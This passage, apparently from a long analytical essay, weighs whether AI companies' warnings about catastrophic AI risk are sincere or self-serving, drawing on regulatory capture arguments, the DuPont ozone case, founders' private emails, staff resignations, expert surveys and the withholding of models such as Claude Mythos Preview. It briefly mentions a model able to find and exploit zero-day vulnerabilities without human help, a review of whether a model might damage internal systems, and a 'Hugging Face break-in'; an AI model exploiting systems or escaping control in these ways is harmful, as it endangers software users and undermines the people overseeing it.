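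Shoker and other critics can be right that companies' warnings draw attention away from military AI even if they are wrong about why the companies issue them. A sincere warning takes up as much time in a hearing as an insincere one, so a legislator who thinks military AI deserves more time should give it more, whatever the labs believe.

### Rules that hold back rivals

The blogger Scott Alexander, who opposes the sceptical case, considers regulatory capture its most popular version (*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, 2026). Sacks and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have argued that the labs want regulation in order to sideline competitors. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that the big labs slow down together and give outside evaluators desks and access badges, and he named METR as a suitable evaluator. Sacks answered that the labs wanted to suspend antitrust law to form a cartel, and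 that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

A sympathetic column, Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), explains how the rules would help a large AI company. Audits are a fixed cost that a large company can absorb but a startup can't. In a hypothetical case, audits costing $20 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a lab earning $20 billion and 40% of the revenue of a startup earning $50 million. The columnist also points out that Amodei's essay calls for transparency and third-party auditing but never mentions product liability. Liability grows with what a product does, so it would fall most heavily on companies like Anthropic.

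A slowdown could protect the leading companies even without new laws. David Bellamy, whose institute in the United Arab Emirates builds open-source AI, estimates that its model is about six months behind the best American ones. He says in NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that whoever has the strongest model during an industry-wide freeze will dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the startup Cohere, told NPR that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few labs with the most computing power and capital. The writer Cory Doctorow argues in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026) that the American giants would love to stop fighting each other and to be protected from China, and that they have found a story that might get them both.

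The economics of this account are sound, and legislators have most reason to worry about it, but it has problems as an explanation of the warnings. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all say they support slowing down, but only one company can have the strongest model, so a freeze would leave the others behind it. They would still be ahead of the startups, which may be enough for them. The proposal to slow down has also led four customers to sue Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal deal that will slow improvements to the subscriptions they pay for. An approval process triggered by a model's size, which the Townhall columnist fears, could spare most startups, because few of them train models large enough to trigger it.

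Sacks proposed a test of his own, writing that if the labs insist on their own regulatory framework, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory ...". But a lab that was terrified of its models would also insist on regulation, and would probably ask for the kind it understood best, so we can't use the test to distinguish fear from self-interest. The sceptics have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion, and Bellamy and Frosst work for competitors that a freeze would hurt. A listener who discounts the labs' warnings because they suit the labs has to discount the sceptics' claims for the same reason.

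### Goodwill before a share sale

Marcus called the talk of a slowdown "pre-IPO marketing" and saw it as an effort to deal with the public backlash against AI. Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press much the same in September. According to the report, which ABC News carried, the companies use the alarm to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they need fresh capital. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* adds that the labs have a practical reason to favour delay, because they are struggling to finance and build enough data centres for the next generation of models. A company that has to wait for data centres anyway could present the delay as caution.

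*Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Steve Randall, 2026) reports that Altman said in September that an OpenAI listing would be "ill-advised" at that moment, while Anthropic went on pursuing one at a valuation of $2 trillion. This complicates the idea that the warnings were meant to sell shares that autumn, since OpenAI gave them and then didn't list. Michael Burry, the investor who foresaw the American housing crash, argues that putting off the IPO also helps OpenAI, because it gives the company time and strengthens the impression that its technology is powerful enough to need extraordinary precautions, according to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*. He may be right about OpenAI, but if going public and not going public both count as signs of marketing, neither is evidence that the warnings are marketing.

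Commentators disagreed about whether the warnings would help Anthropic's share sale. Some saw Hubinger's post as calculated fear marketing, and others as what Axios called a "nightmare communications gaffe". Big Technology said the episode might weaken both labs' momentum towards an IPO. The Townhall columnist cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's filing would list the backlash against AI as a risk to the business, so the company evidently knew that public fear could hurt it. Anthropic's shares rose on the first day, so the warnings didn't ruin the sale, but nobody knows what the shares would have fetched without them.

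The general public shows less goodwill. Gioino cites a Gallup survey in which nearly half of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, and a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans said they trust AI only rarely or sometimes. Amodei denies that his warnings caused these attitudes and blames the industry's failure so far to deliver the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases. The polls don't show whether he is right, but they make it unlikely that the warnings have succeeded as public relations.

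### Whether the plots would be bad business

Alexander thinks all the stories about corporate plots are "clearly false". He cites what the labs' leaders said before they had companies and what experts outside the industry believe, and adds that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Big Technology reaches a similar view. It argues that pauses and slowdowns would damage these companies so much that the warnings do the opposite of what good marketing should do.

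This reply is a good argument against the idea of a master plan. Executives who only wanted revenue could have talked about productivity and cures, and avoided the lawsuit, the nervous customers and the president's hostility. To the extent that they foresaw these consequences and spoke anyway, their choice is evidence that they meant what they said.

Alexander's argument works less well against more modest versions of the sceptical case. Companies do make expensive publicity mistakes, as Pan Am did, so a company could really be following a strategy even if it is a foolish one. The gains and losses may also come at different times. A founder who is about to sell shares could care more about this quarter's investors than about the voters who will want his data centres closed in two years. Serazio's version doesn't require anyone to have a plan. If frightening talk happens to attract money,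 the companies whose founders talk that way will tend to raise more of it and grow, even if every founder is sincere. Alexander's argument doesn't rule out that possibility, which is the one that best fits corporate buyers' liking for Anthropic's caution.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In a 1983 article for the magazine *Regulation*, the economist Bruce Yandle called alliances between the sincere and the self-interested "bootleggers and Baptists". His example was laws in the American South that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because the laws shut their legal competitors one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers quietly profited. Yandle thought regulation lasts longest when it has both kinds of supporter.

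A bootlegger's support doesn't make the Baptist a hypocrite, and it has no bearing on whether Sunday drinking does harm. In AI, the independent scientists who warned about superintelligence before the labs existed are the obvious Baptists, and Sacks and Burry cast the labs as the bootleggers. Yandle's two groups were different people, but a lab may contain both, or have a chief executive who is both. A founder can seriously worry about extinction and also notice that the rules he favours would burden his rivals more than him.

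The two motives lead to different views on the details of a rule. Baptists and bootleggers both want the shops closed on Sunday, but only the Baptists want the police to look for illegal stills. It is therefore useful to ask what an AI company thinks of measures that would reduce the danger at its own expense. The Townhall columnist's point about liability raises such a question, and it is a better question than Sacks's because a frightened company and a calculating one might answer it differently. Leaving liability out of one essay is only weak evidence, though, since the essay was about the pace of development.

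### DuPont and the ozone layer

The chemical company DuPont shows that a warning can be both profitable and well founded. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, drift into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, disputed the science but promised Congress, and then the public in a 1975 newspaper advertisement, that it would stop making the gases if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. For the next decade it resisted further controls, and around 1980 it cut back its research on substitutes.

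British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits, and a year later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFCs by half. But when three senators reminded DuPont's chief executive, Richard Heckert, of the old promise, he replied in early March 1988 that the evidence did not call for dramatic reductions. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

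People still disagree about why DuPont came to support regulation. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in a 1997 article, *There's Money in the Air*, that DuPont saw a chance to replace a cheap commodity with more profitable substitutes, which customers would buy only if regulation forced them to. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, reported that some European officials suspected this at the time, but he rejected the idea that DuPont secretly had substitutes ready. On a more charitable reading, DuPont was responding to new scientific findings and preferred one global rule to a harsher American one. The timing fits both accounts, because the findings also made regulation more likely, which made the substitutes more valuable.

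The danger from CFCs was real whatever DuPont's motives were, and the chemistry stayed the same when the company's interests changed. Molina and Rowland shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen for their work on ozone. A government would have made a serious mistake if it had rejected limits on CFCs because DuPont stood to gain from them, or if it had believed the company in the 1970s, when DuPont stood to profit from doubt about the danger.

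Governments never had to take DuPont's word about the ozone layer, because scientists outside the company could measure it themselves. Nobody outside an AI lab has a comparable way to measure the dangers of a model that the lab hasn't released.

### From motive to belief

A company can gain from a warning it would have given anyway, and some sceptics grant that the speakers are sincere. In *Is there a '10%' chance AI kills us all*, Vinay Prasad lists the warnings' advertising value and their use in regulating competitors out of existence, but says he has no doubt that the people giving them are sincere. He objects that he has heard many sincere prophecies in medicine that turned out to be wrong.

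A motive can also influence what a speaker believes. Philip Ball argues in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of men so brilliant that nobody else can understand their creations, and has done so with such success that it now seems to believe the myth. Founders who believe this about themselves would be sincere in their warnings and still overstate the danger. The profit motive is therefore a reasonable ground for doubting a warning's reliability, but poor evidence that the speaker is pretending.

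The sceptical reading is most likely to be wrong when the speaker has seen something the listener hasn't. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the labs work with models weeks before the public does and see early training data on future ones months ahead. A researcher reporting honestly on such a model will sound much like a salesman to someone who has only used an older chatbot.

Newport's own view moved in this direction. When he coined "doom trolling", he argued that if the labs believed their warnings, they were morally bound to stop work at once, and if they didn't, they were exploiting the anxiety of millions. By September, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he still thought the labs had no idea how to build superintelligence, but conversations with people connected to them had persuaded him that commitment to futurist ideas drives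 much of their recklessness. He blames that commitment for the experiments that led to the Hugging Face break-in. If he is right, legislators who assume the labs are motivated only by profit will misjudge them badly, because the labs may keep taking risks that are no longer profitable.

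## The insider case: what staff and founders said, and what they gave up

Newport changed his mind about the labs' motives after talking to people connected with them, and others who know that world have reached the same view. The blogger Sean Goedecke has spent his adult life on the fringes of the movement that worries about superintelligence. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, he writes that he finds the movement's main fear too silly to believe but has no doubt that its members feel it. He warns that anyone who assumes a hidden motive will be "deeply confused" by what they say and do.

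The insider-plausibility position rests on what founders said before they had products, what they wrote in private, what their staff have said and given up, and how many people with no stake in the companies share their fear. If the companies are only pretending to be afraid, they must have faked or arranged all of this evidence, and some of it would have been much harder to fake than the rest.

### Before there was a product

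In October 2013 Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, joined Yudkowsky and three others for a long discussion about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. Alexander dates Amodei's concern to this meeting, and says the labs' leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies.

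The record of the meeting doesn't quite support that. It shows Amodei taking the subject seriously, but mostly as a sceptic. According to a summary that MIRI (2014) published with the participants' approval, Yudkowsky described an AI that is told to maximise smiling faces and covers the universe with them, and Amodei found that kind of failure implausible. In the transcript, which MIRI also released, Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because nobody could see exactly how its perception worked.

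By July 2017 Dario Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI, then a nonprofit with about 55 staff. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, an episode of a careers podcast, Wiblin (2017) asked him why anyone should worry. Amodei said he saw no reason in principle why AI couldn't destroy humanity, and that people should treat this as a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but terrible outcome. He rejected MIRI's view that it was the likely outcome, and thought there was perhaps a better than 50% chance that the way to make AI safe would become clear in time. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm and said he wasn't trying to slow AI down.

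These statements show that Amodei believed AI posed some danger before he had a company, though not necessarily as much as he describes now. His alarm has grown with both the power of the models and his financial stake, so we can't tell from the timing alone which caused it.

Amodei's preferred remedy is better evidence of his sincerity, because it has changed less. On the same podcast, he said he hoped that AI labs would cooperate rather than race. Alexander, drawing on a *New Yorker* investigation, recounts that in 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that the labs form a coalition and eventually work with an international body like NATO. Amodei therefore wanted something similar to his 2026 plan for a joint slowdown, which Sacks calls a cartel, when OpenAI had no market to protect.

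It is hard to believe that Amodei faked all this, because he would have had to take up an obscure worry in 2013 in the hope that it would benefit him many years later. The 2017 interview would have been easier to fake. OpenAI depended on donations, and Amodei named Musk, Altman and the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz as its main donors. The podcast's web page also invited listeners to apply for jobs on the safety team. OpenAI had no product, but it still had a mission to promote to donors and potential recruits, some of whom were afraid of AI.

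### What they wrote in private

Musk is suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose, and the case has made many of the founders' private messages public. *OpenAI email archives*, an online compilation, includes a May 2015 email from Altman to Musk. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. In June Altman wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In November he proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

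Private correspondence offers some evidence of sincerity, because a company faking its fear for the public would have little reason to keep doing so in private. But Altman had a reason to express fear in his letters to Musk, who was known to fear AI and could pay for the project. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* argues that Altman appealed to Musk's fears and kept telling him that OpenAI would be what he wanted. In 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's co-founders, complained to Altman that they didn't understand his "cost function", and asked whether AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people in all areas) was truly his main motivation.

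Private messages expressing fear are stronger evidence of sincerity when the fear went against the writer's interests. That same year, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that his proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Brockman noted Musk saying that he was supplying about 70% of OpenAI's cash. If Sutskever and Brockman had only wanted the project to prosper, they would have hesitated to tell him that. Musk left within months.

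The founders had other reasons to resist Musk, though. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes private notes from September 2017 in which Brockman called this "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought Musk's terms would destroy the founders' freedom to choose and "the economics". Hedley recalled that when he presented his plan for a coalition, Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

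OpenAI replied by publishing longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). In notes from a call that September, Sutskever suggests defining the mission as minimising existential risk by building friendly AGI, and Musk says that they must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground". In November Brockman wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Both OpenAI and Musk's lawyers chose extracts that helped their own side. Together, the extracts show people who talked about saving the world and about getting rich in the same weeks, apparently without finding it odd.

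In one of his entries, Brockman applies a test of sincerity to Musk. He had heard that Musk wouldn't put his personal fortune into OpenAI because he was saving it for Mars. If Musk really thought AGI would come first and change everything, Brockman wrote, "then why not?"

The lawsuit also gives some evidence that the founders' warnings were sincere, because it produced no note admitting that the danger was a story for donors. Such a note would have greatly helped Musk's lawyers, who had to show that the founders deceived him when he donated. Roytburg considers Brockman's notes the most damaging single piece of evidence on that point, and those are about money and legal structure.

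The *New Yorker*'s April 2026 investigation makes it harder to trust the labs on the word of insiders. It drew on memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Amodei, which its reporters described as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Tech Brew reports that one of Sutskever's memos lists patterns in Altman's behaviour, starting with "Lying", and that Amodei wrote in his notes, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Both men later founded rival companies, and both may have been unfair to Altman. But anyone who believes Amodei's warnings because insiders vouch for him has to accept that insiders have also spoken against Altman.

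### Staff who spoke and staff who left

Jacob Coxon spent three years as a researcher, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His resignation posts drew a distinction between the two companies' staff that most of the coverage left out. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the risks well and race anyway. If he is right, the insider case for sincerity is much stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI.

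Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who stayed at Anthropic, made concessions in their replies that the company is unlikely to have scripted, since it is preparing to sell shares on its reputation for safety. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone could also be read as a boast about the technology. But he also wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to get one, as Axios reported. Marks added that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

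They were not alone. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the automation of AI development. To fake this concern, the companies would have needed many people to pretend in public and keep pretending after they left. Former employees who have fallen out with a lab would have good reason to expose the pretence, but those who speak up tend to complain instead that the company is more dangerous than it admits.

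Some insiders have also risked money to voice their concerns. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. He now runs a nonprofit that warns about AI and puts the chance that it kills everyone at about 80%, according to Alexander. After its exit terms became public, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' vested equity, so he did not lose the money. But the loss he expected when he refused matters more for judging his sincerity than the outcome does, because someone with no criticism of OpenAI would have had little reason to risk that much for the right to criticise it.

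Leaving can also bring rewards. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, an audience few researchers get while they keep their jobs. A person can build a career on having resigned. But Coxon left two months before any of his equity would have vested. If he had mainly wanted fame, he could have waited and had the money too. He may have thought a warning would count for more before the share sale, but a sincere person would have the same reason to leave then.

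These sacrifices are evidence mainly of the sincerity of the people who made them, and those people no longer speak for the labs. Most of the people who still do have given up much less. Those who left support the companies' case mainly by describing, once they no longer had jobs to protect, what their former colleagues say in private.

### People without a stake

The companies could not have faked the views of outside academics. Alexander cites a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half of the respondents put the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority.

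These results help us judge the labs because they show how common the fear is among people with similar training. If half the field would give a figure like Hubinger's, it would be surprising if nobody at a frontier lab believed it. On these results, believing in a 10% risk of extinction is ordinary among AI researchers, though critics sometimes write as though the belief were so strange that only someone with a product to sell would claim to hold it.

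The precise numbers deserve less trust. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical researcher put a 5% chance on AI advances causing extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% on this happening because people lost control of advanced AI. The second figure can't be higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. Many respondents were probably expressing a rough sense of alarm rather than calculating a probability. People who worry about AI may also be more likely to answer a survey about it.

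Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known worried scientists outside the labs. Alexander stresses that neither is affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023. He left to talk about the danger, giving up both his job and the motive to promote Google's products. Alexander quotes him putting the risk at 10% to 50%, though he has also given a range of 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning with them, isn't worried, but he has a commercial stake that they lack.

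Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, founded an alignment nonprofit, and later put the odds of doom shortly after AI reaches human level at "50/50". In 2026 he rejoined OpenAI, citing a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He was giving much the same warning while he was away, so his alarm can't be a product of his new position.

### How much the agreement is worth

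The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in a 2001 article, *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, how much weight a layperson should give to agreement among experts. He argued that once some experts have endorsed a claim, another expert's agreement adds weight only if that expert was more likely to agree if the claim was true than if it was false. A guru's followers who would repeat whatever he said add no weight to his claims, however many there are.

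Suppose that any researcher who examines the evidence is twice as likely to be frightened if AI is very dangerous as if it isn't. If five researchers judge separately and all are frightened, a listener who initially put the probability of serious danger at 0.5 should raise it to about 0.97. If four of them just copied the first one's opinion, the listener should raise it only to about 0.67. If each of the four did a little checking, enough for each opinion to multiply the odds by 1.1, the listener should raise it to about 0.75.

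Lab staff are probably closer to the last case than the first. They read the same essays, attend the same talks and eat lunch together. They also choose where to work. Amodei told Wiblin in 2017 that OpenAI was very selective and that a large fraction of its people thought in terms of eventually reaching AGI. Anthropic has presented itself as the safety-minded lab since 2021, which attracts applicants who are already worried, so it is not very surprising that its researchers are frightened.

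This objection weakens the case that the danger is real much more than the claim that the staff are sincere, since people who pick up a fear from their friends are still afraid. Selection even strengthens the claim of sincerity, because a company that hires people who are already worried doesn't need them to fake concern.

A shared culture could weaken the insider case, because where worry is the norm, employees may express more of it than they feel in order to fit in. Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority could mean that senior people see more, or that people who express concern get promoted. I know of no good way for an outsider to distinguish the two, but neither would explain why someone gives up their equity.

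### Beliefs that pay

Money can also change what people believe, without anyone lying. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave students the file of a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and had them bargain as plaintiff or defendant. Before bargaining, the students guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. The plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $18,600 more than the defendants'. Among other students, who learned their side only after reading the file, the gap was about $6,900.

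Amodei believed AI could destroy humanity before he had a stake in Anthropic, so the stake can't have created that belief, though it may have affected how the belief developed. His confidence that Anthropic should be among the companies building AI deserves more suspicion, because it arose along with the company.

OpenAI's founders anticipated that financial stakes could be a problem. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk that researchers' financial upside should be "uncorrelated to what they build", and suggested paying them partly in shares of Y Combinator, the startup investor he then ran. Eleven years later Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

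A fortune like that gives its owner a motive to believe that AI will be enormously powerful, and also that his own company can keep it under control. Motivated reasoning could therefore make insiders underestimate the danger as easily as exaggerate it. It most clearly favours the belief that the world is better off if they build AI themselves. Musk said he backed OpenAI because Google's Larry Page was careless about safety. One reader of the email archive suspected that if Page had been careful, Musk would have found some other fault in his competitors.

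### Sincere, and possibly wrong

Newport accepts that the staff are true believers and thinks this makes matters worse, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way. He wants outsiders to intervene because the labs are "far too weird" to reform themselves. He also says that just making today's language models bigger won't produce a superintelligence, and he sees the labs' hope that AI will design its own successors as a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s.

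Newport is right that sincerity doesn't prove good judgement or good conduct. His confidence about the technology is less convincing. One reader commented on his essay that the best models had gone from scoring under 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard test of reasoning without language, to solving it within the year. METR's researchers had also found that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research, an early step in the process Newport dismisses as a trope.

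Sincere believers can also work for a company whose announcements serve other ends. *What just happened?*, an essay on the history of alignment research, argues that a pragmatic approach to the field helped the three leading labs push towards AGI "under the banner of safety". OpenAI's early emails show how this can happen even when nobody is faking concern. In December 2015 Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement launching OpenAI was to attract top talent, and the opening paragraphs they drafted promised to benefit humanity without mentioning that AI might destroy it. A few weeks later Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, partly because an unscrupulous group might misuse what it shared. Until then, he thought, sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". His fear seems real, but OpenAI still based what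 it told the public about openness on its hiring needs.

A company's leader can also express more concern than its staff do. When the *New Yorker* asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, a company representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Five months later, Altman warned the Security Council that humanity could lose control of the future to AI.

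## Withholding a model as evidence of sincerity

A company that withholds a model it could sell loses more sales the longer it waits. This makes withholding the model better evidence of sincerity than anything a spokesman can say, but outsiders can judge the size of the loss only if they know what the company gave up and why.

A company that withholds a model gives up the sales it would have made between the day it could have launched and the day it did. That period is usually shorter than the delay the company talks about, since every model needs some testing. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and put it on sale 195 days later, and few people called that withholding. A company may also have reasons to wait other than safety. It may lack the computing power to serve a large model to millions of people, find the model too expensive to run, or still be working on it. Google DeepMind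 announced the models Chinchilla and Gato in 2022 and had not released them by June 2026, because they were research projects and not products.

Who can use the model in the meantime also matters, because a lab can keep a model from the public while selling it to chosen customers and using it to build the next one. Outsiders need to know, too, whether the danger turned out to be real. That mainly shows whether the warning was accurate, but a company that repeatedly withheld harmless models and benefited from the publicity would start to look calculating.

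### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text coherently for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was releasing only a much smaller version, because people might use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, and said that it wasn't sure the decision was right and that other researchers could probably build the same model. It then released larger versions in stages, shared the largest with selected partners, and published the full model in November.

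Judged by what OpenAI gave up, its delay in releasing GPT-2 is weak evidence that the company was worried. OpenAI lost almost no revenue by waiting, because it had no product in 2019 and began selling access to its models only the following year. The announcement also brought it a great deal of attention and ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs.

Other groups' decisions are better evidence. OpenAI reported in a follow-up that Hugging Face decided not to release its own large GPT-2 model, and that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large versions of GROVER, a similar system. Academics with nothing to sell were taking the same precaution, so the worry was at least normal in the field that year, though they may also have been following OpenAI's example.

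Anthropic's first delay got less publicity. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Anthropic said it had waited because it didn't want to speed up AI progress, and that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had since narrowed.

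In hindsight this may have been the most expensive delay in the industry's history, because ChatGPT became the name most people know. But the delay is evidence of sincerity only if Anthropic expected to lose by it, and in 2022 hardly anyone, OpenAI included, expected a chatbot to attract 100 million users within months. Anthropic was also a young company with few staff, which gave it an ordinary reason to be slow. The delay is hard to explain as a stunt, though, because Anthropic didn't announce in 2022 that it had a model too dangerous to release, and so got no publicity from the delay at the time.

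The delay later caused a quarrel at OpenAI. In a 2023 report, CSET used the release of language models as a case study in how companies signal their intentions, and contrasted Anthropic's restraint with the rush that ChatGPT had set off. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board. According to the New York Times, Altman complained to her that the report criticised OpenAI and praised a competitor, and told colleagues that this was dangerous for the company while federal regulators were investigating OpenAI. Toner defended it as an academic paper. A few weeks after it was published, Toner and other board members voted to dismiss Altman. He returned within days, and Toner then left the board.

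The board had other complaints about Altman, so the paper doesn't explain his dismissal. But his reaction to the paper suggests that by 2023 a reputation for restraint was valuable to a lab, with both regulators and customers. A company might therefore delay a model to earn that reputation, though Anthropic would have needed a lot of foresight to plan this in the spring of 2022.

### Claude Mythos Preview

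By April 2026 Anthropic had a large business and many competitors, so it had much more to lose by holding a model back. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not sell the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could, without human help, find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. Attackers could use the same skill, so Anthropic restricted the model to organisations that would use it for defence.

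The warning was about break-ins, and in the same document Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks from the model remained low. The decision to withhold Mythos is therefore evidence about whether Anthropic's leaders believed what they said about hacking, but little evidence about whether they fear that AI will kill everyone. Anthropic added in a footnote that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model, which makes the decision more informative.

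Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let defenders repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners and says more than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. It also set prices for participants of $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they put in and $125 per million the model produced. So the company still expected some revenue, and the credits required it to supply computing power rather than spend $100 million in cash.

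On 9 June Anthropic put the same underlying model on general sale as Fable 5, with added safeguards. In October Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer but disadvantaged Anthropic. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one was holding back its Mythos-class models from February to June, about which he wrote that "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company over a leaked draft of an AI bill, so he had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large.

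Four months probably overstates how long Anthropic kept back a model it could have sold. The version it had on 24 February was an early one for its own staff. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the version partners received in April was much stronger than an early one that some testers had used. Anthropic was evidently still improving the model for part of the four months. The nine weeks between the announcement and the general release are a better estimate.

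Even nine weeks can matter in this industry. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of hacking skill and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. By October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. Amodei's claim that Anthropic gave up part of a real lead is therefore plausible, at least for hacking, although he didn't put a dollar figure on what the company gave up.

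Anthropic had other reasons to wait. Mythos was large and expensive to run, and the company was already struggling to meet demand for its existing products, according to iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. A restricted release also made it harder for Chinese companies to copy the model by training their own on its answers. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, expected labs to keep more of their best models private for a mix of such reasons, including safety. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether the talk of danger was meant to hide a shortage of computing power. If Anthropic couldn't have served the model to the public in April anyway, it lost very little by waiting.

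A chip shortage would explain why Anthropic delayed the model but not why it restricted the model on release. Fable 5 passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older and weaker model, and Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Penn, conceded that this would also catch some legitimate work, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A company that was only short of chips could have raised the price, and Anthropic did charge twice as much for Fable 5 as for its Opus models. It didn't also need to give paying customers worse answers. Amodei said in October that competitors sometimes promote their own models by pointing to how strict Anthropic's biology safeguards are. The safeguards may be better evidence of sincerity than the delay, because they still inconvenience customers every day, while the delay ended after nine weeks.

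Withholding the model also cost Anthropic only sales, because the company kept whatever help the model gave its researchers. In February, it let its own staff use an early version widely after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. Anthropic described this review as a first, so it was taking some care.

### Doubts about accuracy and doubts about sincerity

Many criticisms of Mythos were about whether Anthropic was right, but critics often presented them as evidence that it was pretending. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, questioned both Anthropic's claims and its sincerity. She noted that Anthropic had given no false-positive rates, which measure how often the model reported flaws that weren't there, and no comparison with existing automated security tools. These omissions made the claims hard to assess, but a sincerely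 alarmed researcher might leave out the same things.

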